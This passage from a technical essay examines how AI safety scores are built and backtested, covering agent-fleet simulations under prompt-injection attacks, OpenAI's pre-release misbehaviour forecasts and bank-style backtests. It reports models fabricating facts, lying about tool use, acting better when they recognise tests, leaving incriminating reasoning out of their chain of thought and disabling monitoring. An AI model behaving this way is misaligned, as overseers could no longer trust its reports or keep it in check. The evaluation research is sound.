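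A failure that occurs on one prompt in 100,000 has about an 11% chance of appearing among AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, and about a 1% chance of appearing in either of the other two tests. Fixed tests also cover only harms that somebody thought of in advance. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed cover only known risks with predetermined triggers, and all three scores rely mainly on tests of that kind.

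AILuminate's violation rate and the Systemic Risk Index's headline score are reasonable for ranking systems if readers accept their weights. SHARP's ranking also depends on its scale, but only among systems with similar scores.

### The scores against the axioms

The table below applies the axioms to the loss each design records. This loss is a mark of 0 or 1 for AILuminate, 100 minus the item score for the Systemic Risk Index, and the log-risk $L$ for SHARP. A "yes" means the formula satisfies the axiom on those losses, whether or not they reflect real harm. The column for the index covers its worst-case view, and the next column adds the capability weighting.

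| Requirement | AILuminate violation rate | AILuminate grade | Systemic Risk Index | Index with capability weight | SHARP's ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | yes | only with a fixed reference | yes | yes, at equal capability | yes |
| Translation invariance and positive homogeneity | yes | no | yes | no | yes, on the log scale |
| Subadditivity | yes | grades cannot be added | yes | no | yes, on the log scale |
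| Worsens when the most severe failures become more harmful | no | no | slightly, up to the top mark | slightly, up to the top mark | strongly, up to a cap set by a constant |
| Independent of other systems' results | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Elicitable | yes | only through the violation rate | yes, if each item runs in every variation | yes, on the same condition | only together with VaR |

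## Simulations of AI agents that share a model

A fixed test runs one system on one prompt at a time, so its score contains no information about whether many copies of the system would fail together. Researchers can study joint failures in a simulation, where they set how strongly the failures depend on each other. Nagaraj and Lee, whose audit of the coherence axioms is described above, simulate customer-service agents that can move money.

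### Losses in a single session

Their simulation has 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which the agent could take a harmful action. In 3% of sessions an attack occurs, such as instructions hidden in a customer's message. An attack makes harm more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach, all at once:

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful financial action per step | 0.4% | 18% |
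| Share of the damage that the company cannot recover | 15% | 75% |
| Multiplier for the reach of the action | 1 | 2.5 |

Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action rises from about 5% to 91%. Some harmful actions are large, irreversible transfers, with a median of $80,000, and these are also more likely during an attack.

The expected financial loss is $1,775 per session. An evaluator who estimated the average probability, severity and reach separately and then multiplied them would get $838, less than half the true figure, because all three are high in the same sessions. The error is larger for losses that the company can partly recover. Across all sessions, the average chance of harm per step is 0.93%, the average unrecovered share is 16.8% and the average reach is 1.045, which multiply to about 0.0016. Multiplying the factors within each kind of session and then averaging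 gives 0.0107, more than six times as much. The error in the total loss is smaller, probably because most of that loss comes from irreversible transfers, whose recovery rate is zero with or without an attack. An evaluator can avoid the error by treating attacks as a separate situation with its own failure rate and severity.

Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A test set with few attacks would therefore miss almost the entire tail.

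### One limit, two measures

Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 on the financial loss at the 99% level. Without safeguards, value at risk (VaR) is about $17,000 and expected shortfall (ES) about $166,000, so the system exceeds the limit on both measures. As they add more human review and make the agent's actions easier to reverse, VaR eventually falls below the limit, but ES stays above it.

The reason is that reviewers block only 90% of the harmful actions they examine. Even with as much review as possible, an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 still gets through in about 0.066% of sessions. That is too rare to affect VaR at 99%, but it adds to ES at least

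$$\frac{0.00066 \times 50{,}000}{0.01} = 3{,}300 \text{ dollars}$$

which is already above the limit. The choice of measure therefore decides whether the company may deploy the agent at all. The 53% of safeguard combinations reported earlier as acceptable pass only because the financial limit applies to VaR. None pass when it applies to ES.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the company has to remove the agent's ability to make such transfers. In a simplified version of the model, in which review cannot stop irreversible transfers, the cheapest acceptable design prevents about 99% of them. A separate rule allowing a catastrophe in at most 0.1% of sessions would require preventing only about 90%. The ES limit is stricter here because it also accounts for the size of each transfer, but the 0.1% rule could be stricter under other assumptions about size and frequency.

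A per-session limit can also look stricter than it is. At a million sessions a year, a rate of 0.066% results in 660 irreversible transfers, and the 0.1% rule would permit 1,000.

### Fleets of 256 agents

The fleet simulation asks how much capital, or its equivalent in safeguards, each agent needs at the 99% level:

| Fleet | Requirement per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 |
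| 256 independent agents | $153 |

The two fleets differ only in how attacks cluster. Each agent's session gets a random number, and an attack occurs if the number falls below a threshold, which happens 3% of the time. In the shared-model fleet, a common factor accounts for 55% of the variance of that number. If an attack hits one agent, a given other agent has about a 23% chance of being hit too, compared with 3% in the independent fleet.

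The $782 figure can be roughly reconstructed from these assumptions:

1. The expected recoverable loss is $59 per agent. Nearly all of it comes from the 3% of sessions under attack, so an attack costs about $1,850 on average.
2. When the common factor is at its worst level in a hundred, about 41% of the agents are under attack at once.
3. Multiplying 41% by $1,850 gives about $760 per agent. Chance variation among 256 agents adds a little more.

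In the independent fleet, the share of agents under attack stays close to 3%, so the requirement is much nearer to the expected loss.

The $782 figure is 65% below the requirement for a single agent, so Nagaraj and Lee's claim that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit" is too strong. Even in the 1-in-100 case, more than half of the agents are not under attack.

They could more accurately claim that the credit stops growing. By the same rough calculation, an infinitely large fleet would still need about $760 per agent, so adding agents beyond 256 barely lowers the amount needed per agent. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for a simpler model, in which every agent loses 1 unit in a shock that occurs 3% of the time and also has independent losses that average 0.15. In a large fleet the independent losses average out, but the worst 5% of cases include every shock. ES at 95% is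 therefore $0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75$ per agent, while the expected loss is 0.18.

The fleet figures are limited as evidence about ES in two ways. Nagaraj and Lee do not specify whether the requirement is VaR or ES, but the reconstruction suggests VaR, since ES for the shared-model fleet would be about $1,000. The figures also cover only recoverable losses. If they come from the same sessions as the $1,775 estimate, they leave out about 97% of the expected financial loss.

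Scores for single agents cannot measure this clustering. When Nagaraj and Lee raise the common factor's share of the variance from 55% to 80%, no agent exceeds its per-session limit, because each still faces an attack 3% of the time. A regulator who cares about simultaneous failures needs a separate limit on the fleet's total loss.

### When agents influence each other

Agents can fail together even when they don't share a model. Nagaraj and Lee simulate a fleet of agents that run on separate models but copy their peers' behaviour more under stress. Per agent, ES at 95% is 0.29 and the expected loss is 0.17, and the gap remains however large the fleet grows. They conjecture that real agents become more deferential under stress, but nobody has tested this yet.

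They also simulate a compromise that spreads from agent to agent, either through shared tools or by persuasion. Suppose each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through tools and 0.4 through persuasion. Either route alone produces only small outbreaks, because each agent compromises fewer than one other on average. With both routes open, the average is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the fleet. An evaluator who tested each route separately could approve both and miss this risk, much as testing two agents separately misses the harm they create when connected.

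### Measured correlations between models

Nagaraj and Lee state that they chose their parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The simulation is good evidence about how VaR and ES respond to the same losses, but not evidence that attacks occur in 3% of real sessions or that the common factor's share is 55%. Several studies have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, which helps in estimating the common factor's share.

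Most of these studies use questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models used as judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and the panel was about as informative as two independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

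These correlations are not directly comparable with the 55% in the simulation, which is a correlation between the underlying random numbers. The ordinary correlation between the attacks themselves is only about 0.2. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports both kinds for 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. The ordinary correlation between errors was 0.53 and the underlying one was 0.78. If the fleet simulation used 0.78, about 64% of agents would be under attack in the 1-in-100 case, and the requirement would rise to roughly $1,200 per agent, still well below $2,245.

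Mathematical mistakes may be a poor guide to safety failures, for which there is less evidence. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from three families. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, including 159 where only one model did and 18 where all seven did. Given each model's failure rate, about 1,370 prompts would have received a harmful response if the models had failed independently, and about 370 if their failures had overlapped as much as possible. The observed number is much closer to full overlap, partly because about half of the prompts were harmless and rarely caused any model to fail. Still, a prompt that received a harmful response from one model usually did not receive one from all seven.

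Copies of one model share more weaknesses than different models do. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that small models built from the same pretrained model were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, even after separate rounds of safety training. Vulnerabilities differed noticeably more between models pretrained separately on the same data, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Two products with different names may therefore share most of their weaknesses if their developers started from the same pretrained model.

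None of these studies fully supplies the missing parameter, because they give every model the same prompts, whereas deployed agents serve different customers. Two identical agents fail together only if similar attacks reach both of them, so the correlation between failures in a fleet also depends on how widely attackers spread an attack that works.

### Why lower correlation may not help much

A developer might respond by using models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type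 of classifier it rose slightly.

For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and error correlation $r$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. Pairing a model with a less accurate one from another family can therefore lead to more joint errors than pairing it with a more accurate one from its own family.

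With more than two models, even exact correlations for every pair do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of the prompts, and every pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. With those same pairwise figures, all three might fail together on a quarter of the prompts or on none. In practice, Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by the type of dependence that Nagaraj and Lee use. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that Nagaraj and Lee's simulation could understate the chance of a fleet-wide failure even with the right correlation. An evaluator who wants to know how often several systems fail together should give them the same attacks and count the joint failures.

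## Forecasts compared with deployed models

Nagaraj and Lee chose the attack rates in their simulation, so its results cannot show whether a risk figure is accurate. Checking accuracy requires a forecast of how a model will behave and a count of what it did after release. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues backtests safety figures by providing both for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

### How the study works

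Williams and colleagues followed five steps:

1. They sampled recent conversations with a deployed model at random and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet.
4. A grader, the language model GPT-5 Thinking, marked each reply for every kind on the list. The share of flagged replies was the forecast.
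5. After release, the same grader marked the new model's real replies.

The data consist of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Most of the others cover forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

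The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, file attachments and software that calls the model directly. People who plan to misuse a model may prefer some of those channels, so the rates there could be quite different.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes a day later. The team therefore finished the forecasts in the main analysis before seeing the results but after the model's release.

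### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

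OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates from three releases. The correlation on a log scale is 0.91, and the median error is a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, and these differences change little from one model to the next, so anyone who knows which misbehaviours are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

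Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Challenging Prompts is a set of tests that OpenAI already publishes for its models. It uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, 13 of the 27 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. In three of its six misses, Challenging Prompts predicted no change because none of the models failed any of the extremism prompts.

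For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Small changes matter less, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large. The record over all 27 changes, where the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times, is therefore a better guide to how much to trust a new forecast.

The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a large fall from GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which ruled out changes in what users ask. Any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment or chance. This gap accounted for most of the largest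 errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed.

### The simulation against an assumption of no change

A rate is the mean of a loss that equals 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise, so it is elicitable. Williams and colleagues chose the penalty for comparing forecasts in advance. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $k$ the actual share of flagged replies, the penalty is

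$$S(p) = -\bigl[k \log p + (1-k)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

The penalty is lowest on average when $p$ is the true rate. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would have a lower average penalty over the 20 categories than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. The data did not support this (p-value 0.66). The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 categories, but its average was slightly higher.

This result depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. For rare events, the extra penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

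$$k\,(r - 1 - \log r), \qquad r = p/k$$

so an error by a given factor costs more when the misbehaviour is more common. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation lost about 73 times as much on fabricated facts as it gained on extremism. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the lower average. In the April analysis, Williams and colleagues had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this one number raised the $p$-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

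The formula also penalises a forecast of twice the actual rate about 1.6 times as heavily as a forecast of half the rate. A safety evaluator would probably want the reverse, since an underestimate gives false reassurance. The penalty $y/x + \log x$, discussed earlier and also consistent for the mean, punishes underestimates more. It also treats an error by a given factor equally whether the misbehaviour is rare or common. The no-change forecast still wins under this penalty, but only because of calculator hacking. Without that category, the simulation is ahead under this penalty but still narrowly behind under the study's.

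The simulation predicted more accurately than rates derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before release gave a $p$-value of 0.13.

The simulation may still be useful when rates change. In the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast 8 times. But selecting categories where the rate changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage.

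### From 20 rates to one score

Williams and colleagues did not combine the rates, so their study leaves open whether an aggregate score would be accurate. Summing their published figures for the nine categories of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts covers gives a predicted fall of about 6% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and an actual rise of about 22%. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of all four large changes among the nine categories, but it wrongly predicted small falls in sexual content and harassment, which make up most of the total. For the two earlier releases, it correctly predicted the direction of the total.

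The forecast for the total also depends on the weights. If hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors each had triple weight, the same simulation would have predicted a rise in the total. Accurate forecasts of individual rates therefore don't guarantee an accurate forecast of the score. A developer who wants to publish an aggregate should choose its weights in advance and backtest the aggregate itself.

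The study does not validate severity weights either, since it counts every flag as one. It also does not validate a tail measure. The 20 rates add up to about 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies, so expected shortfall (ES) at 95% per reply is just a multiple of the mean loss, as explained earlier. A tail measure for a whole week would require forecasting how failures cluster, which the study does not do.

OpenAI grades severity from 0 to 4 in a separate simulation of coding agents used by its own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Neither model had a flag at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The two models can be ranked by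 these counts without assigning numerical weights to the levels, but the counts are not estimates of harm.

There is some evidence that such forecasts match how models behave in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast more level 3 actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI observed increases of similar size when it monitored the model inside the company. However, part of the simulation used conversations from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier.

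### Failures too rare to simulate

A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of 1 million, so the forecast would rest on a count of zero. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count so that no forecast is exactly zero. For a count of zero in 200,000 conversations, roughly the number available from GPT-5.2, this would give an estimated rate of 1 in 400,000. That estimate is 25 times too high, and it would be the same for a model that never caused a catastrophe.

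The check after release would usually miss a wrong forecast, because a sample of 700,000 real conversations has only about a 7% chance of including the failure. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher threshold, about 1 in 35,000, and even that assumes the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times.

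Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy, but have not tested it. An evaluator would divide conversations into groups, simulate the risky groups more often and then correct for the extra sampling. For example, suppose that all the catastrophes occur in the 1% of conversations that touch on dangerous topics. The failure rate in that group is then 1 in 100,000. Simulating 1 million replies from the group would produce about ten failures, and multiplying the observed rate by the group's share gives

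$$0.01 \times \frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

A random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 failures on average.

The gain depends on knowing where failures occur. If half of them arise in ordinary conversations, the risky group accounts for only half the true rate, and a sample of ordinary conversations will probably miss the other half. Sampling old conversations also cannot find failures that those conversations never trigger, such as misuse of a tool the earlier model did not have.

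### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is misleading if models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a model fails in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will fail in about 0.11% of tests and 0.96% of real conversations. No axiom for risk measures prevents this, because the error is in the losses used to calculate the score.

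Williams and colleagues measured signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2. They also looked at tests designed to reveal scheming, meaning deception or sabotage by the model:

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
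| The model's reasoning considers how others will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

Simulated conversations look much more like real use than the scheming tests do. The classification in the first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, but this ability doesn't imply that the model behaves differently when tested. The model mostly picked up obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

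The 26.8% figure is also an example of how pooling can mislead. It combines 15 sets of tests, and in eight of them Williams and colleagues found no mention of a test in the model's reasoning. One large set, about sabotaging safety evaluations, had a rate of 43.7% and supplied more than half the samples. Weighting the sets equally would give an average of about 4.5%.

Simulation is harder for agents because a new model's actions may need responses from files and services that have since changed, so another language model has to imitate those responses. Williams and colleagues gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. When a judge had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources,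 it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

More recent results are less encouraging. In its simulation of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test, but this removes only the cases where a model stated its suspicion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of its own samples from Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

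Some of these suspicions have ordinary causes. According to a reply under a forum version of the study by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger them in both real and simulated use.

### Reliance on automated graders

The same grader produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study tests whether forecast flags match later flags, not whether the flags match harm. If the grader misses half of all violations in both settings, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

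False alarms can also make forecasts look better than they are. If a misbehaviour is flagged in 12 of every 100,000 replies, a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would account for about 10 of those 12 flags. The forecast and the outcome would then be similar mainly because both include the same kind of false alarms. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare misbehaviour and that the grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others.

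Detecting deception often requires reading the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of intent, which is less reliable if the model leaves more of those signs out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If graders miss more deception as a result, both the forecast and the measured rate will fall, and a backtest will not detect the problem. People would need to check a sample of replies independently, including some that the grader passed as safe.

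### Checks by outsiders

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations. To find out whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

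*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore challenge a reported rate that is far too low, but not one that is slightly too low. If a developer reports 1 case per 100,000 replies and an outsider's simulation gives 50, the developer should explain the difference. A result of 3 would be well within the usual error.

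Errors were much larger for six misbehaviours connected with agents and tools, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short conversations. These six, which include fabricating facts and lying about tools, account for about three quarters of GPT-5.4's flags in the main study. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty.

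Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that both rankings cover, the order was almost the same as in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations (a rank correlation of 0.97). They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about a model's behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, less serious failures, which would be a familiar weakness of averages. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but this does not rule out a bias that both judges share. They also had no real rates from the other developers to compare with.

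### Forecasts for later models and by other developers

OpenAI published similar forecasts before releasing GPT-5.5. It later explained in the GPT-5.6 document that it could not validate them fairly, because it had changed its simulation and measurement so much that the real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. A developer could avoid this problem by running the old measurement alongside the new one for one more release. A regulator who wants backtests should require this, because otherwise a developer can escape an unfavourable comparison by updating its methods.

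The GPT-5.6 document contains new forecasts, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also reports median simulation errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These errors were measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so they leave out the error that arises when users ask a new model different things and are not comparable with the forecast errors for GPT-5.4.

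No other developer appears to have published forecasts of misbehaviour rates and then compared them with how a released model behaved in real use. In the closest work, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method to forecast rare failures from a small set of prompts, but they checked the forecasts against larger sets of test queries, not live conversations. A customer comparing OpenAI's forecasts with another company's safety scores therefore has a track record only for OpenAI's forecasts, and it comes mainly from a single release.

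## Backtesting a score against incident records

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it holds its users' conversations and counted the same kinds of flag before and after release. A score that estimates harm is harder to check because it must be compared with incidents in which harm occurred. Banks routinely compare their risk figures with their actual losses, and regulators raise a bank's capital requirement if the results are bad.

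### How banks count exceptions

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has banks that use their own risk models forecast value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level for each trading day. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the forecast. In 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones and determines a multiplier for its capital requirement:

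| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there is no single pass mark. If regulators rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of correct models. They would also accept 12.8% of models whose forecasts are too low on 3% of days instead of 1%, and 43.9% of those whose forecasts are too low on 2% of days. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject a correct model but would accept 77.9% of the models whose forecasts are too low on 3% of days. The amber zone is for results that either a correct or an incorrect model could plausibly produce. A bank in that zone can present more information about its model before the regulator acts.

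The multiplier partly corrects the error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's figure is really VaR at 98%. The fifth exception raises the multiplier by about 13%, which is close to the gap between VaR at 98% and at 99% for normally distributed losses. A regulator could similarly scale up developers' future risk estimates after too many incidents.

Banks can't improve their results by losing data, because a day counts as an exception if its loss or forecast is unavailable.

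### Capital from expected shortfall, backtests from VaR

The Basel Committee now has banks calculate capital from expected shortfall (ES), but it still backtests value at risk (VaR) by counting exceptions, the days when a loss exceeds the VaR forecast. Two banks with four exceptions each are both in the green zone, even if one bank's losses slightly exceeded its forecasts and the other's were fifty times as large. Carver reported in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that regulators considered the VaR test sufficient, although it ignores the size of tail losses, and measuring that was the main reason for moving to ES.

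The Committee had several reasons for keeping VaR. When it proposed the change in 2013, many people believed nobody could backtest ES because it is not elicitable. The VaR test is also simple, since it needs one yes or no per day and its error rates follow from the binomial distribution. And the capital calculation covers longer periods, during which a bank's positions change, so the Committee tests a separate one-day figure.

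Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, proposed three tests of ES. Written for losses, the one they consider easiest to use is

$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{T(1-\alpha)} \sum_{t:\,y_t > v_t} \frac{y_t}{e_t}$$

where $T$ is the number of periods, $y_t$ the loss in period $t$, and $v_t$ and $e_t$ the forecasts of VaR and ES. The sum includes only losses above VaR. $Z$ averages zero if the forecasts are correct and is negative on average if they understate the risk. It falls when there are more exceptions and when the exceptions are larger.

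In their simulations of 250 days, Acerbi and Székely gave the ES test $Z$ and the VaR count the same false alarm rate of about 4%. When heavy-tailed losses were 22% larger than forecast, $Z$ detected the error 52% of the time and the VaR count 37%. When losses were 53% larger, both detected it more than 90% of the time. But when the tail became much heavier and the variance stayed the same, both detected the change only about 12% of the time. A test that uses the entire forecast distribution detected it 49% of the time.

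The ES test is less useful when failures are rare and equally severe. Model B, which causes a loss of 100 in 0.1% of conversations, has a VaR of 0 and an ES of 2 at the 95% level. Over 1,000 conversations, $Z$ is 1 minus the number of failures, so the test amounts to counting incidents.

#### Testing continuously

These tests fix the number of observations in advance. A regulator who checks the results every week and acts on the first bad one will raise false alarms more often than the stated rate. Wang, Wang and Ziegel developed a backtest that avoids this problem by using e-values, which are measures of evidence that a regulator can multiply together over time. For ES, the regulator calculates after each period

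$$R = \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{(1-\alpha)(e-v)}$$

If the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast is not too low, $R$ is at most 1 on average. The regulator starts with 1 and multiplies it each period by $1-\lambda+\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before that period's outcome is known. If the forecasts are sound, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The regulator can therefore check the product as often as they like and reject the forecasts if it reaches 20.

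For model B, $R$ is 0 after a harmless conversation and 1,000 after a failure. With $\lambda = 0.001$, each failure roughly doubles the product, and 1,000 harmless conversations reduce it by about 63%. If the true failure rate is twice the forecast, the product takes more than 8,000 conversations on average to reach 20, by which time about sixteen failures have occurred instead of the forecast eight or so.

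### What a score must state

A bank's VaR forecast contains everything needed for a backtest. The event is a loss above a given amount, the period is one day, the exposure is the bank's current positions and the probability is 1%. A developer could make a comparable statement about an AI agent: "In the next quarter, users will run 100 million sessions. There is a 5% chance that in more than three of those sessions the agent will enter another organisation's systems without permission." If incidents are independent, this implies an average of about 1.4 incidents per 100 million sessions. Publishing that rate as well would let an evaluator adjust the forecast if users run 200 million sessions instead.

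An AILuminate grade of Good does not predict how many incidents will occur after release, so no number of incidents could show that the grade was wrong.

The same is true of ratings given in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July, argues that various kinds of harm are "low", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. The report explains in some detail what it means by catastrophic harm, but it attaches no probabilities, exposure or period to the two ratings, so an incident record could not be used to tell which was right.

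METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR and Anthropic therefore agree on the "low" rating for different reasons, and Anthropic's reasons might still apply to a more capable model while METR's would not.

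Two other METR reviews have the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's earlier verdict that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Basel's rule for missing data does the opposite. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

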